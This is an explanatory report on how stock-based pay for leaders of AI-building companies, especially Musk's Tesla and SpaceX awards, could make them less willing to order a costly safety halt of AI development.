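# Stock-based executive pay tied to AI growth and its effect on willingness to halt AI development

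## How equity pay works and why it might discourage a halt

Equity pay is pay in company shares or rights to shares, so its value depends on the share price. It is the largest part of what chief executives of big American companies earn, and it gives them a personal stake in every decision that affects that price. At companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), one such decision is whether to halt development. A chief executive who comes to think an AI system is too dangerous to train or release can order a halt, but this will probably reduce the company's revenue and share price. If most of the chief executive's wealth is in those shares, ordering a halt is personally expensive. Whether this makes a halt less likely depends on the terms of the awards, how very rich people respond to losses, and who else in the company can overrule the chief executive.

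### Salary, shares and options

Salary is now a small part of top executives' pay. Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026) covers 337 chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. For 2025, their median salary was $1.3 million, their median stock award was $10.9 million, and their median total pay was $17.7 million. These figures use each award's value on the day the board grants it, and the executive can end up receiving far more or far less.

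A stock award can be restricted stock or restricted stock units. Restricted stock is shares that the company grants now and the holder loses if stated conditions of service or performance are not met. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share, or its cash value, later if similar conditions are met. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that price. More than half of the companies in the Associated Press sample granted no options.

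Suppose a share trades at $100 and a board wants to pay an executive $10 million. It can pay cash, grant 100,000 shares, or grant 250,000 options to buy shares at $100, with each option valued at $40. The table shows what each package would be worth on the day the options expire. Its last row adds a performance condition to the shares.

| Form of pay | Price falls to $50 | Price stays at $100 | Price rises to $200 |
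|---|---|---|---|
| Cash salary | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| 100,000 shares | $5m | $10m | $20m |
| 250,000 options to buy at $100 | $0 | $0 | $25m |
| 100,000 shares, earned only if the price reaches $150 | $0 | $0 | $20m |

When the price halves, the salary is unchanged, the shares lose half their value, and the options are worth nothing at expiry. Before then, they might still be worth something because the price could recover. The option holder gets nothing whether the price ends at $90 or at $10, which is why options have a reputation for encouraging risky strategies. Ordinary restricted stock encourages gambling less because it keeps some value in a bad year.

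The condition in the last row is a simple performance target. Larger awards are often split into tranches, each earned separately by meeting its own target. A market-value milestone is a total stock-market value that the company must reach before the executive earns a tranche. Fortune describes a clear example at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 its chief executive, Rick Smith, gave up bonuses and all but $31,000 a year of salary. In return, he would get a tranche of stock for each $1 billion increase in the company's value, from $2.5 billion to $13.5 billion. He met every goal within five years. An operational milestone is a target for products, output or profit. Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk combines both kinds of milestone. The *2026 Equilar/Associated Press CEO Pay Study* (Batish, 2026) values the award at $132.3 billion.

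Shares vest when they become the holder's own, which can be years after the company hits the target that earned the tranche. Until then, the holder usually cannot sell them and remains exposed to changes in their price.

The compensation committee, a group of directors, sets the terms of executive pay and later judges whether the executive met them. Wachtell Lipton's *Compensation Committee Guide* (2026), a law firm's manual for such directors, sets out the stock exchanges' rules for these committees. The New York Stock Exchange requires every member to be an independent director, meaning someone from outside management with no material business ties to the company, but exempts companies where one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, bars chief executives from meetings while the committee deliberates or votes on their pay.

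The committee has some discretion over pay. Wachtell Lipton advises directors that they may need to use their own judgment when unforeseen events make preset financial goals a poor measure of performance. Outsiders have limited say over pay. The SEC, the American securities regulator, enforces disclosure but regards the amount and type of pay as a business decision outside its jurisdiction. Shareholders cast a say-on-pay vote, but it is only advisory.

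### Why boards pay in shares

The standard justification for equity pay starts from the fact that owners cannot watch every decision a manager makes. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service that involves some delegated decisions. Shareholders are principals and the manager is their agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would want. The principal can spend money on monitoring or set up incentives that make the agent want what the principal wants.

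Jensen and Meckling analyzed an owner who sells part of a company and stays on to run it. While the owner holds every share, a dollar of company money spent on a nicer office costs the owner a dollar. After the owner sells 5% of the shares, it costs the owner 95 cents. In general, a manager who holds a fraction α of the shares bears α of each dollar that a decision takes from the company's value. As α falls, the manager spends more on things that only the manager enjoys. Jensen and Meckling thought it probably mattered more that a manager with a small stake has less reason to put effort into finding profitable new ventures.

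Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The estimate included pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal, so it implies an effective ownership share, α, of about a third of one percent. Jensen and Murphy considered this far too low. According to the World Economic Forum's *How should CEOs be paid?* (2014), they complained that executives were "paid like bureaucrats" and argued for more pay in stock and options.

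Boards did grant more, though not as the two economists had expected. Murphy, looking back on the work, recalls that they had imagined options replacing salary and bonuses. Companies piled options on top instead, and inflation-adjusted chief executive pay in the S&P 500 tripled in less than a decade. (Murphy puts most of the blame on the unintended effects of laws that Congress had passed to restrain pay.)

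The α calculation also applies to a halt. If a halt cut a company's value by $10 billion, an executive with the average exposure that Jensen and Murphy measured would lose $32.5 million, and a founder who owned a fifth of the company would lose $2 billion. Shareholders want equity pay to have this effect, because a manager who shares their losses will not give up $10 billion of the company's value without good reason.

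### Harm to people who own no shares

Shares align a manager's interests with those of shareholders and nobody else. Jensen and Meckling explicitly assumed in their model that outside owners care about the company only through its effect on their wealth or cash flows. That simplification is reasonable for a firm whose mistakes mostly hurt its investors, but it fits badly when a decision can do great harm to strangers.

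Suppose that continuing an AI programme adds $10 billion to a company's value, after subtracting any harm shareholders expect to bear, but does $30 billion of expected harm to people who own no shares. Continuing then causes an overall loss of $20 billion. A manager who owns a fraction α of the company still gains α × $10 billion by continuing, and the $30 billion of harm doesn't reduce that gain, however large α is. More equity aligns the manager's interests more closely with those of shareholders, who in this case benefit from continuing despite the overall loss.

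Managers have consciences too, of course. Let *m* be the sum that this manager would personally give up to prevent the harm. If money and conscience are all that count, the manager halts only when

*m* > α × $10 billion.

For the executive with average exposure the bar is $32.5 million, and for the founder with a fifth of the shares it is $2 billion. Raising α means the manager loses more money by halting, but it doesn't change the harm or the manager's concern about it. Jensen and Meckling listed charitable contributions among the private benefits that a manager might buy with company money. In their model, a halt that protects outsiders at the shareholders' expense is also a private benefit, and equity pay discourages it for the same reason that it discourages waste.

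The company may bear some of the harm through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, and its share price will then reflect that. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so its liability for a true catastrophe would fall well short of the damage. Investors also cannot price a danger they don't know about, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks that the most advanced AI systems pose to society, describes developers' safety practices and testing as highly opaque. The paper also cites competition as a reason for companies to race ahead at the expense of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) adds in a footnote that managers' incentives at these companies probably also favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. It proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophe, which would give insurers a reason to enforce minimum precautions.

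Murphy describes a further problem that arises even when only shareholders' money is at stake. By the early 2000s, Jensen and Murphy had watched the shares of many technology companies rise far above any sensible value and then collapse. Executives may see from internal data that the price is too high, but those whose wealth is in stock and options have little reason to hasten the correction. Jensen and Murphy struggled to find a pay scheme that would give executives a reason to do so. A safety halt can also reveal that the price is too high, because investors learn from it that revenue they have already priced in will come late or not at all.

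The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 spread losses far beyond its own investors. The World Economic Forum article notes that Lehman had very high employee share ownership and came closer than any other bank to what advocates of equity pay recommended. Its example shows that heavy share ownership does not always prevent risk-taking, though a single case cannot show that the ownership caused the risk-taking.

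### Stopping alone and stopping together

A costly halt is a decision to stop or delay training or releasing an AI system for safety reasons, at a material loss to the company. The definition includes the loss because shelving a product that was going to fail anyway is not evidence of what a leader would sacrifice.

A unilateral halt does more than postpone a company's revenue. Customers can move to a competitor and may not come back, and staff can leave too. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company would have a strong incentive not to pause if it expected many of its best researchers to leave during a pause, and that those who left would speed up rivals that kept going. This weakens the safety case for stopping alone as well as the business case. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts say no single company can credibly slow down by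 itself, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

In a coordinated pause, several companies stop together, by agreement or under a law. Each still loses time and revenue, but none loses its place to another participant, so a leader who fears being overtaken has much less reason to oppose it. However, if share prices across the industry assume fast growth, a pause that binds everyone could lower them all at once, and a leader with a large shareholding would lose wealth whatever competitors did.

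The distinction matters for reading what AI leaders have said in 2026. In early September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race alone and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Days later, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summarized as choosing safety over growth, even at a cost. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, found the most detailed plan in an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. The plan calls for the leading companies to coordinate with help from the American and other democratic governments, and eventually for work with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI also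 backed pacing and more cooperation across the industry.

The September statements are offers to stop together. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A leader can sincerely support a coordinated pause and still be unwilling to order a unilateral halt, so the statements are weak evidence about whether a leader would halt alone.

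### The argument in five premises

In the argument that pay discourages a halt, "leader" means anyone who could order one, whether a chief executive, a founder or a controlling shareholder.

1. A halt would cut the leader's wealth, because the shares the leader already owns would fall in value.
2. The terms of the leader's awards add to the loss, because a halt can put market-value or operational milestones out of reach.
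3. Losses of this kind change the decisions of people like these.
4. The leader has the power to decide whether the company halts.
5. Nobody else, inside the company or outside it, corrects the choice.

Conclusion: the way companies pay these leaders makes a halt less likely than it would otherwise be.

The forum post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* makes a related but narrower argument about the staff who assess dangers, rather than the top executive. Its proposal is based on the same worry, that people are badly placed to judge whether a system is too risky when their savings depend on the answer.

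The argument would hold even without the award terms, because a halt would still reduce the value of leaders' ordinary shares, though they would lose less. It would fail if leaders this wealthy did not mind losing part of their fortunes, or if someone else made the decision. If a board or government reliably stepped in, the leader would have the same motives, but they would no longer affect the outcome.

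Equity pay may only make a leader less willing to halt than they would be without it. A leader with billions in stock might still order a halt, and ambition or fear of a rival might lead someone with no stock to refuse. Because those motives also discourage a halt, a company's failure to halt is not by itself evidence that pay was the reason.

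## Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk

The argument's second premise is that the terms of a leader's awards add to the cost of a halt. Readers can check this for Elon Musk because Tesla, the electric-car company he runs, has published the contract for his latest award. The board granted him 423,743,904 shares of restricted stock, about 12% of the company, on September 3, 2025, and shareholders approved the award that November. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), an SEC filing that includes the contract, lists three targets for products that run on AI: driver-assistance software, driverless taxis and robots.

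### Twelve tranches

The award has 12 equal tranches of 35,311,992 shares. Each requires Tesla to reach a set market value and to have met a certain number of the award's 12 operational milestones. Musk earns the first tranche when Tesla is worth $2 trillion and has met any one operational milestone. The second requires $2.5 trillion and any two. For each further tranche up to the tenth, the required market value rises by $500 billion and the number of operational milestones by one. The eleventh requires $7.5 trillion and any 11 operational milestones, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all 12. Tesla was worth about $1.08 trillion on the day of the grant, according to its *Schedule 14A* (2025), a presentation that urged investors to vote for the award.

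To reach a market-value milestone, Tesla's average market value must meet the target over both the past six months and the past 30 days, so a short spike in the share price is not enough. Once Tesla has reached a milestone, it still counts even if the price falls the next day. Each tranche requires both a market-value and an operational milestone, which Tesla can reach years apart. Directors with no personal interest in the award judge whether Tesla has met the targets, and Musk earns nothing until they certify that it has.

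### What counts as a robot, a robotaxi or a subscription

| Operational milestone | What counts |
|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles delivered | Every Tesla vehicle since the company's first, counted when control passes to a third party or when Tesla first puts the vehicle into service as a robotaxi |
| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | A daily average of 10 million over three consecutive months, including one-off purchases but not free trials |
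| 1 million bots delivered | Mobile products using AI, other than vehicles, delivered since September 3, 2025 |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | A daily average of 1 million over three consecutive months, run by Tesla or on its behalf, with no human driver in the vehicle |
| Adjusted EBITDA of $50bn, $80bn, $130bn, $210bn and $300bn (five milestones) | The total for any four consecutive quarters |
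| Adjusted EBITDA of $400bn (three milestones) | The same, in three separate periods that do not overlap |

FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driving software. Despite the name, the contract requires only an advanced driving system with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". The version Tesla sells to the public requires a driver to watch the road, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts subscriptions to it towards the award. Tesla could therefore meet this milestone with driver assistance alone. Each subscription counts separately, even if one customer holds two.

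A bot is "any robot or other physical product with mobility using artificial intelligence" made by or for Tesla. The contract lists Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as an example, but a bot doesn't have to look like a person, and a robot lawnmower would seem to qualify. A bot counts as delivered only when control of it passes to a third party (or it meets a similar test that Tesla uses in its accounts), so a million robots working in Tesla's own factories would probably not count.

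The robotaxi definition is the only one that rules out a human driver. One car can count towards three milestones at once, as a delivered vehicle, an FSD subscription and a robotaxi.

Tesla calculates adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit, by adding interest, tax, depreciation, amortization, impairment and stock-based pay back to net income and excluding gains and losses on digital assets. Because depreciation doesn't count, Musk can spend any amount on factories and AI data centres without making these targets harder to meet, though spending on research does count against them.

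### Vesting, service and the deduction

Musk can vote the shares in a tranche as soon as he earns it, but they vest years later. Shares he earns by September 3, 2030 vest on March 3, 2033, and shares he earns later vest on September 3, 2035, when the ten-year performance period ends. He must also hold shares for at least five years after earning them, though he can sell some to pay the tax due when they vest.

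Musk must remain chief executive until the vesting date, or serve as an executive in charge of product development or operations whom disinterested directors have approved. If he leaves by choice, he loses any unvested shares. If Tesla dismisses him without cause, or he dies or becomes disabled, the shares he has already earned vest at once. For the last two tranches, he must also produce a plan for choosing the next chief executive, and the directors must approve it.

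At vesting, Tesla deducts $334.09 per share, the share price on the day of the grant. Musk can pay this in cash or give up shares of equal value. If the price at vesting is *P*, each share is worth *P* − $334.09 to him, or nothing if *P* is below $334.09. The deduction makes the award more like a stock option than ordinary restricted stock. *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a note by the pay consulting firm Meridian, compares the award to a stock appreciation right, which pays only the rise in a share's price.

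The contract can also excuse Musk from some product targets after events outside Tesla's control. In a takeover, the operational milestones no longer apply, and the number of tranches he earns depends only on Tesla's market value or the buyer's price, whichever is higher. Kirkham (2026), in *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*, reported that Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had both formed committees to discuss a merger, which could give Musk the voting control he wants at Tesla without meeting any milestone. If the merger counted as a takeover under the contract and valued Tesla at less than $2 trillion, he would lose every tranche.

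### Progress by late 2026

Musk had earned nothing from the award by the time Tesla published its third-quarter results on October 21, 2026. The shares closed that day at $386.47, according to a Tencent News report (苏, 2026). Tesla (2026) reported 3,752,431,984 shares outstanding in January, which would put its market value at about $1.45 trillion. The market value needs to rise by 38% to reach the first milestone, then stay there long enough for its six-month average to reach the milestone too.

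Vehicle deliveries are the furthest along. Tesla had delivered 9.7 million vehicles by the end of June, and *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports another 486,532 in the third quarter, for a total of about 10.2 million. At the pace of the past four quarters, Tesla would reach 20 million around mid-2032.

FSD subscriptions stood at 1.74 million, up 67% in a year. If they kept growing at that rate, Tesla would meet the target of 10 million in the spring of 2030. That assumption is optimistic, because 10 million is about the number of cars Tesla has ever delivered. If Tesla instead added about 260,000 subscriptions each quarter, as it did last quarter, it would meet the target in late 2034.

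Tesla has barely started producing robots. 李 (2026), in *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%*, reported that Tesla had built its first production units of Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California. Tesla had planned to keep them for collecting training data. On the earnings call, management expected to deliver robots to outside customers in 2027 and to be making 20,000 a week by the end of that year, according to 郭 (2026), in *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*. If Tesla reaches that rate, making a million robots would take 50 weeks.

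Tesla runs robotaxis without a driver in six metropolitan areas, three in Texas and three in Florida. Its service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses safety drivers, so those cars don't count toward the award's goal of one million robotaxis. The Cybercab, which Tesla designed as a robotaxi, began carrying passengers in Austin in September. By the end of that month, Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly two million miles without a driver, which is very little for a service that needs a million cars. The Cybercab line can build somewhat more than 125,000 cars a year, so it would need up to eight years to build a million on its own. The American road-safety regulator has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

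Tesla's adjusted EBITDA was $15.3 billion over the four quarters to June 2026, about the same as a year earlier and less than a third of the award's lowest target. In the third quarter, operating income fell 56% from a year earlier, which Lambert linked to rising spending on AI and Optimus.

### How many tranches need AI

Only the operational milestones for subscriptions, bots and robotaxis require an AI product. On paper, Musk could ignore all three and still meet the other nine, one for vehicle deliveries and eight for profit. Those nine would earn him nine tranches if Tesla were worth $6 trillion. The tenth tranche would require him to meet one of the AI product milestones, the eleventh two and the twelfth all three.

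The profit targets make this very unlikely. Even if Tesla had spent nothing on research and development in the four quarters to June 2026, its adjusted EBITDA would have been at most about $23 billion, so cutting AI research would not get it to $50 billion. To reach that target at its current profit margin, Tesla would need revenue of about $340 billion a year, up from $104 billion now. A carmaker could conceivably grow that much in nine years by selling cars and batteries. But the $400 billion targets are nearly four times Tesla's current revenue, and it is hard to see where that much profit would come from except robotaxis and robots.

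That leaves vehicle deliveries, which would be enough for one tranche if Tesla also reached the required market value. Tesla's net profit over the four quarters to September 2026 was about $3.2 billion, so the company trades at roughly 450 times its annual profit. That price makes sense only if investors already expect a much larger business, presumably in driverless cars and robots. Even the tranche Musk could earn through vehicle deliveries therefore depends on what investors believe about AI.

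### The first tranche and a two-year stop

The value of the first tranche depends on the share price at the $2 trillion milestone, which depends on the number of shares outstanding. Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended September 30, 2025* (2025) gives 3,325,819,167 shares for October 16, 2025, before the vote. The January figure is about 427 million higher, nearly the size of the award. Tesla therefore seems to count Musk's unearned shares as outstanding, and the contract uses that count to measure market value.

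On the January count, $2 trillion means a share price of about $533:

- 35,311,992 shares × $533 = $18.8 billion
- less 35,311,992 shares × $334.09 = $11.8 billion
- value to Musk before tax = $7.0 billion

The final figure holds only if the share price is still $533 when the shares vest. The share count also lowers the award's best-known valuation, nearly $1 trillion. Meridian calculated $914.8 billion for all 12 tranches after the deduction, but assumed only about 3.23 billion shares. With 3.75 billion shares, a market value of $8.5 trillion means a share price of about $2,265 instead of $2,629, and the award would be worth about $818 billion if Musk paid the deduction in cash.

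Suppose Musk decides that driverless cars are not safe enough, and Tesla stops all driverless service from January 2027 to January 2029. It keeps selling cars and supervised FSD.

The stop might not delay the operational half of the first tranche, because vehicle deliveries would still reach 20 million in about 2032. The stop would matter if subscriptions were on course to meet the requirement sooner. Tesla plans to offer driverless FSD to some customers around the middle of 2027, and without it fewer people might subscribe. If the stop pushed the subscription milestone from spring 2030 to spring 2032, Musk would miss the September 2030 cutoff, and his shares would vest in September 2035 instead of March 2033, two and a half years later.

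The market-value half is more exposed. A simple model of share prices gives a rough idea of the chance of reaching the milestone. If the price moves randomly, with no upward or downward trend in its logarithm, the chance that a company worth *V* reaches a value *B* at some point within *T* years is

2 × [1 − Φ(ln(*B*/*V*) / (σ√*T*))],

where σ is the yearly volatility of the share price and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a volatility of 50%, which is a guess, and the 8.7 years from January 2027 to the end of the performance period. Starting from $1.45 trillion, the chance of reaching $2 trillion is about 83%. If news of the stop cut the share price by 30%, also a guess, the chance would fall to about 65%. Both figures are too high, because the model counts a single day at $2 trillion and the contract asks for a six-month average. The stop makes the first tranche less likely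 but far from hopeless.

A stop would put the last tranche at much greater risk. To earn it, Musk needs Tesla to have a million robotaxis in service and three separate years with $400 billion of adjusted EBITDA. The last full quarter of the performance period ends in June 2035, so the first of those years has to begin by July 2032. After a stop that ended in January 2029, Tesla would have three and a half years to raise adjusted EBITDA from about $15 billion a year to $400 billion. Without the stop it would have five and a half years, which already looks very short.

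### Growth, partial success and safety

Tesla's board defended the award on the grounds that Musk generally gets nothing unless the company grows enormously. To earn all of it, he would have to add about $7.5 trillion to Tesla's value, and the profit targets ranged from about 3 to 26 times Tesla's profit at the time. Because of the deduction, he gains only from increases in the share price since the grant. The board also argued that Tesla had no long-term award to keep Musk and needed him to lead its move into AI and robotics.

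ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote, both recommended voting against the award. One objection is that Musk can collect very large sums for partial success. The share price needed for the first tranche, $533, is only 60% above the price at the grant. If Tesla took the full ten years to reach it, shareholders would have earned less than 5% a year, and Musk would still receive $7.0 billion. At a market value of $2.5 trillion, he could earn two tranches, worth $23.5 billion, by selling cars and driver assistance, without delivering a robot or running a robotaxi. The board could fairly reply that $7.0 billion is about 1% of what the other shareholders would have gained by then. But the early milestones fall far short of the "stratospheric growth" with which Tesla promoted the award.

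The other objection is that the award has no safety condition. A robotaxi counts if it carries passengers without a driver, whatever its crash record, and a bot counts once a customer has it. The contract lets directors dismiss Musk for cause, and he would then lose his unvested shares. But cause is limited to criminal convictions, defying the board, and willful gross neglect or misconduct that materially harms Tesla itself. Tesla's summary of the award mentions clawback only for cases where the company has to correct its accounts and a tranche should not have vested.

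The award gives Musk some reason to avoid accidents, because the payout depends on the share price in 2033 or 2035 and he would bear part of the financial cost of any danger that became public before then. But if he stopped the robotaxis because of a danger that investors had not yet noticed, the share price would probably fall immediately, and the accidents he prevented would not count toward any of the 12 operational milestones.

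## Awards at SpaceX and other companies that build AI

Tesla puts AI into cars and robots. SpaceX, Musk's other large company, also trains frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. It acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, so as chief executive Musk could now order a halt to Grok's training. SpaceX filed its prospectus in May and listed its shares in June. The amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two awards to Musk, one of which pays only if SpaceX builds an enormous amount of computing capacity in space.

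### A Mars colony and 100 terawatts

Both awards are restricted stock. In January 2026 the board granted Musk 1 billion shares in 15 equal tranches, with market-value milestones that rise from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. No tranche vests until SpaceX has also established a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants".

The other award covers 302,072,285 shares in 12 tranches. Its market-value milestones run from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, again in steps of $500 billion. It also requires SpaceX to complete "non-Earth-based data centers capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year". For both awards, Musk must still work for SpaceX when the board certifies the achievement. Ervine (2026) notes in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, a blog post on securities law, that the Mars award has no time limit. The prospectus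 mentions no time limit for the computing award either.

SpaceX added the computing condition when it replaced Musk's original award in March 2026. xAI had granted that award in November 2025 with valuation milestones only, and Musk had already earned the first tranche when SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including the 25,172,695 shares he had earned, which would have been worth $3.4 billion at the offering price of $135. In exchange Musk got shares with ten votes each, which he can vote before they vest.

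At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion, above the first three market-value milestones of the Mars award and the first two of the computing award. The price peaked at $225.64 in mid-June and had fallen to $125.33 by August 4, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). At that lower price the company was worth about $1.64 trillion, still above the same milestones. If the board counts them as met, Musk needs to meet only each award's other condition, the Mars colony or the data centres, to collect those tranches.

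Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) values the two awards at a combined $760 billion if SpaceX reaches their highest milestones. Counting the 556 million new shares that SpaceX planned to sell in the offering lowers the total to about $725 billion. The computing award makes up about $152 billion of that lower total.

### How much computing is 100 terawatts?

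"Terawatts per year" is an odd unit because a watt already measures a rate. The condition probably means adding 100 terawatts of capacity each year, since SpaceX uses the same phrase elsewhere for capacity launched annually, but it could mean a total capacity of 100 terawatts.

Either is far beyond SpaceX's published plans. Its two main data centre sites, in and around Memphis, supply about 1 gigawatt. That is a hundred-thousandth of the target, and it doesn't count towards the award because the sites are on Earth. Musk expects up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The company's stated goal for space is to launch 100 gigawatts a year, a thousandth of the award's figure. Musk puts average US electricity use at around 500 gigawatts in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For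 Solving AI Power Crisis*.

SpaceX estimates that launching 100 gigawatts a year would mean lifting about a million metric tons into orbit annually. On the same assumptions:

- 100 terawatts a year would take about 1 billion tons a year
- at 100 tons per flight of Starship, its new rocket, that is 10 million flights a year
- or about 19 flights every minute

By March 2026 SpaceX had launched roughly 7,400 tons in total. In a February interview quoted by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), Musk predicted a few hundred gigawatts a year of AI in space within about five years. If the condition means total capacity, it is easier to meet, but SpaceX would still need more than three centuries at 300 gigawatts a year.

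The phrase "non-Earth-based" also covers the Moon, where SpaceX hopes to manufacture equipment and launch it without rockets. If factories there could build more factories, SpaceX might reach the target within Musk's working life, but AI would presumably have to run them. Someone who expects AI to advance that fast would think the award more likely to pay out and would see a long halt as a serious threat to it. For anyone with more ordinary expectations, the award is nearly worthless as pay, and a two-year halt would change its value very little.

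The board could also make the target easier. SpaceX rewrote the computing award within four months of granting it, and in January it changed the terms of its chief financial officer's options too.

### Rewarding capacity instead of profit

A profit target gives an executive a reason to care whether customers want a product and how much it costs to run. Profit also reflects harm from a dangerous system, but only the part the company has to pay for.

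The capacity target requires data centres "capable of delivering" the computing, so they would count even if they stood idle, lost money or ran a dangerous model. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while spending $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings. That construction brings the company closer to the capacity target regardless of the losses. The market-value milestones discourage wasteful building to some extent, since investors would eventually put a lower value on a company that built data centres nobody used.

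Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, has options tied to profit. For the years 2025 to 2029, 371,125 of them vest for each $10 billion of adjusted EBITDA, and he earned none for 2025. Until January those options depended on free cash flow, which falls when a company spends on data centres. Adjusted EBITDA, as in Tesla's award, leaves out that spending. AI accounted for about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, so the change removed a financial reason Johnsen would have had to build more slowly.

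The capacity condition does little to discourage Musk from halting Grok while other developers continue. SpaceX also rents computing to other developers. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Musk expects only about 10% of SpaceX's computing to go to training Grok in the long run, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. If Musk stopped training Grok, SpaceX could rent out the spare capacity and keep building. A coordinated pause would be worse for the award, because SpaceX's customers would also stop training and need less computing.

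### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

None of the other four companies has an award like Musk's. The table lists the main equity awards to their top executives. The Microsoft and Nvidia rows describe fiscal 2025 plans.

| Recipient | Form of pay | Targets | Length | AI-specific condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (Mars) | 1 billion restricted shares | Market value of $0.5tn to $7.5tn, and a Mars colony | No time limit | None |
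| Elon Musk, SpaceX (computing) | 302 million restricted shares | Market value of $1.065tn to $6.565tn, and data centres in space | No time limit | 100 terawatts of computing a year |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Stock units, and units in Waymo and Wing | Return relative to the S&P 100; value of Waymo and Wing | 3 years | Value of Waymo |
| Six Meta executives, not Mark Zuckerberg | Stock options | Share price above $1,116 to $3,727 | 5 years | None |
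| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Mostly performance shares | Business targets including cloud revenue; relative return | 3 years | Indirect, through cloud revenue |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Performance shares | Operating income; return relative to the S&P 500 | 1 and 3 years | Indirect, through profit on AI chips |

Alphabet's award to Pichai, its chief executive, includes the only direct AI target outside Musk's companies. He receives units in Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Wing, which makes delivery drones. The March 2026 filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, lists their target values as about $130 million and $45 million. The units can pay up to $260 million and $90 million, according to Briefly's *Alphabet CEO could earn up to $692M under a new equity package*. Investors cannot trade shares in Waymo, so Alphabet's compensation committee decides how much its value has risen.

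Fortune (2026) reported that Pichai also gets $84 million in stock that vests with time alone, and up to $252 million in stock that depends on Alphabet's return compared with other S&P 100 companies. At their target values, the Waymo and Wing units make up about 45% of the award. These units give Pichai a reason to keep Waymo's taxis running but are not directly tied to Gemini, Alphabet's frontier model. A halt to Gemini would affect his pay mainly through Alphabet's share price. If a coordinated pause lowered the share prices of several large technology companies, the comparison would offset part of Alphabet's fall, though the S&P 100 also includes banks and drug makers that a pause would barely affect.

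Meta's executive stock options depend entirely on its share price. In March 2026 the board gave six senior executives, including the heads of technology, product and finance, seven tranches of options each. According to Fortune (2026), the lowest exercise price was 66% above the share price in late April, and the highest implies a market value of $9.46 trillion. Fortune also reported an estimate by Equilar, a pay research firm, that each executive's options would be worth up to $625.6 million if Meta reached roughly that value.

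Under the terms reproduced by OPI Insider (2026), a tranche of Meta's options vests in full if the share price touches its exercise price at any time up to February 14, 2028, whereas Tesla's award requires a six-month average. Because these are options, Meta's executives gain only if the price then rises further. Tranches that miss the deadline can still vest in instalments until August 2030, and the options expire in March 2031, according to Finance News Network's *Meta Offers Executives Massive Stock Option Packages*. A two-year halt would therefore use up a large part of the five years the executives have to profit from a rise.

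Zuckerberg, who controls Meta and could order a halt, is not included in the plan. The plan still matters because he would probably hear about a dangerous system from the people who hold the options.

Microsoft and Nvidia pay their chief executives more conventionally. Microsoft's Satya Nadella received $96.5 million for the year to June 2025, about $84 million of it in stock. Nvidia's Jensen Huang received $49.9 million for the year to January 2025. Microsoft also considers security when setting executives' pay. Performance shares at both companies can pay out in part when results miss the top target, so a setback reduces the award but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

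### Explicit targets, market-value targets and plain shareholdings

Some of these awards tie leaders' wealth to AI by naming an AI product or input as a target, as with SpaceX's data centres, Tesla's robotaxis and the Waymo units. Under such a target, how much a leader would lose from a halt depends on what they stop. Musk would lose nothing under SpaceX's data-centre capacity condition if he halted Grok, but taking Waymo's taxis off the road would directly reduce the value of Pichai's units.

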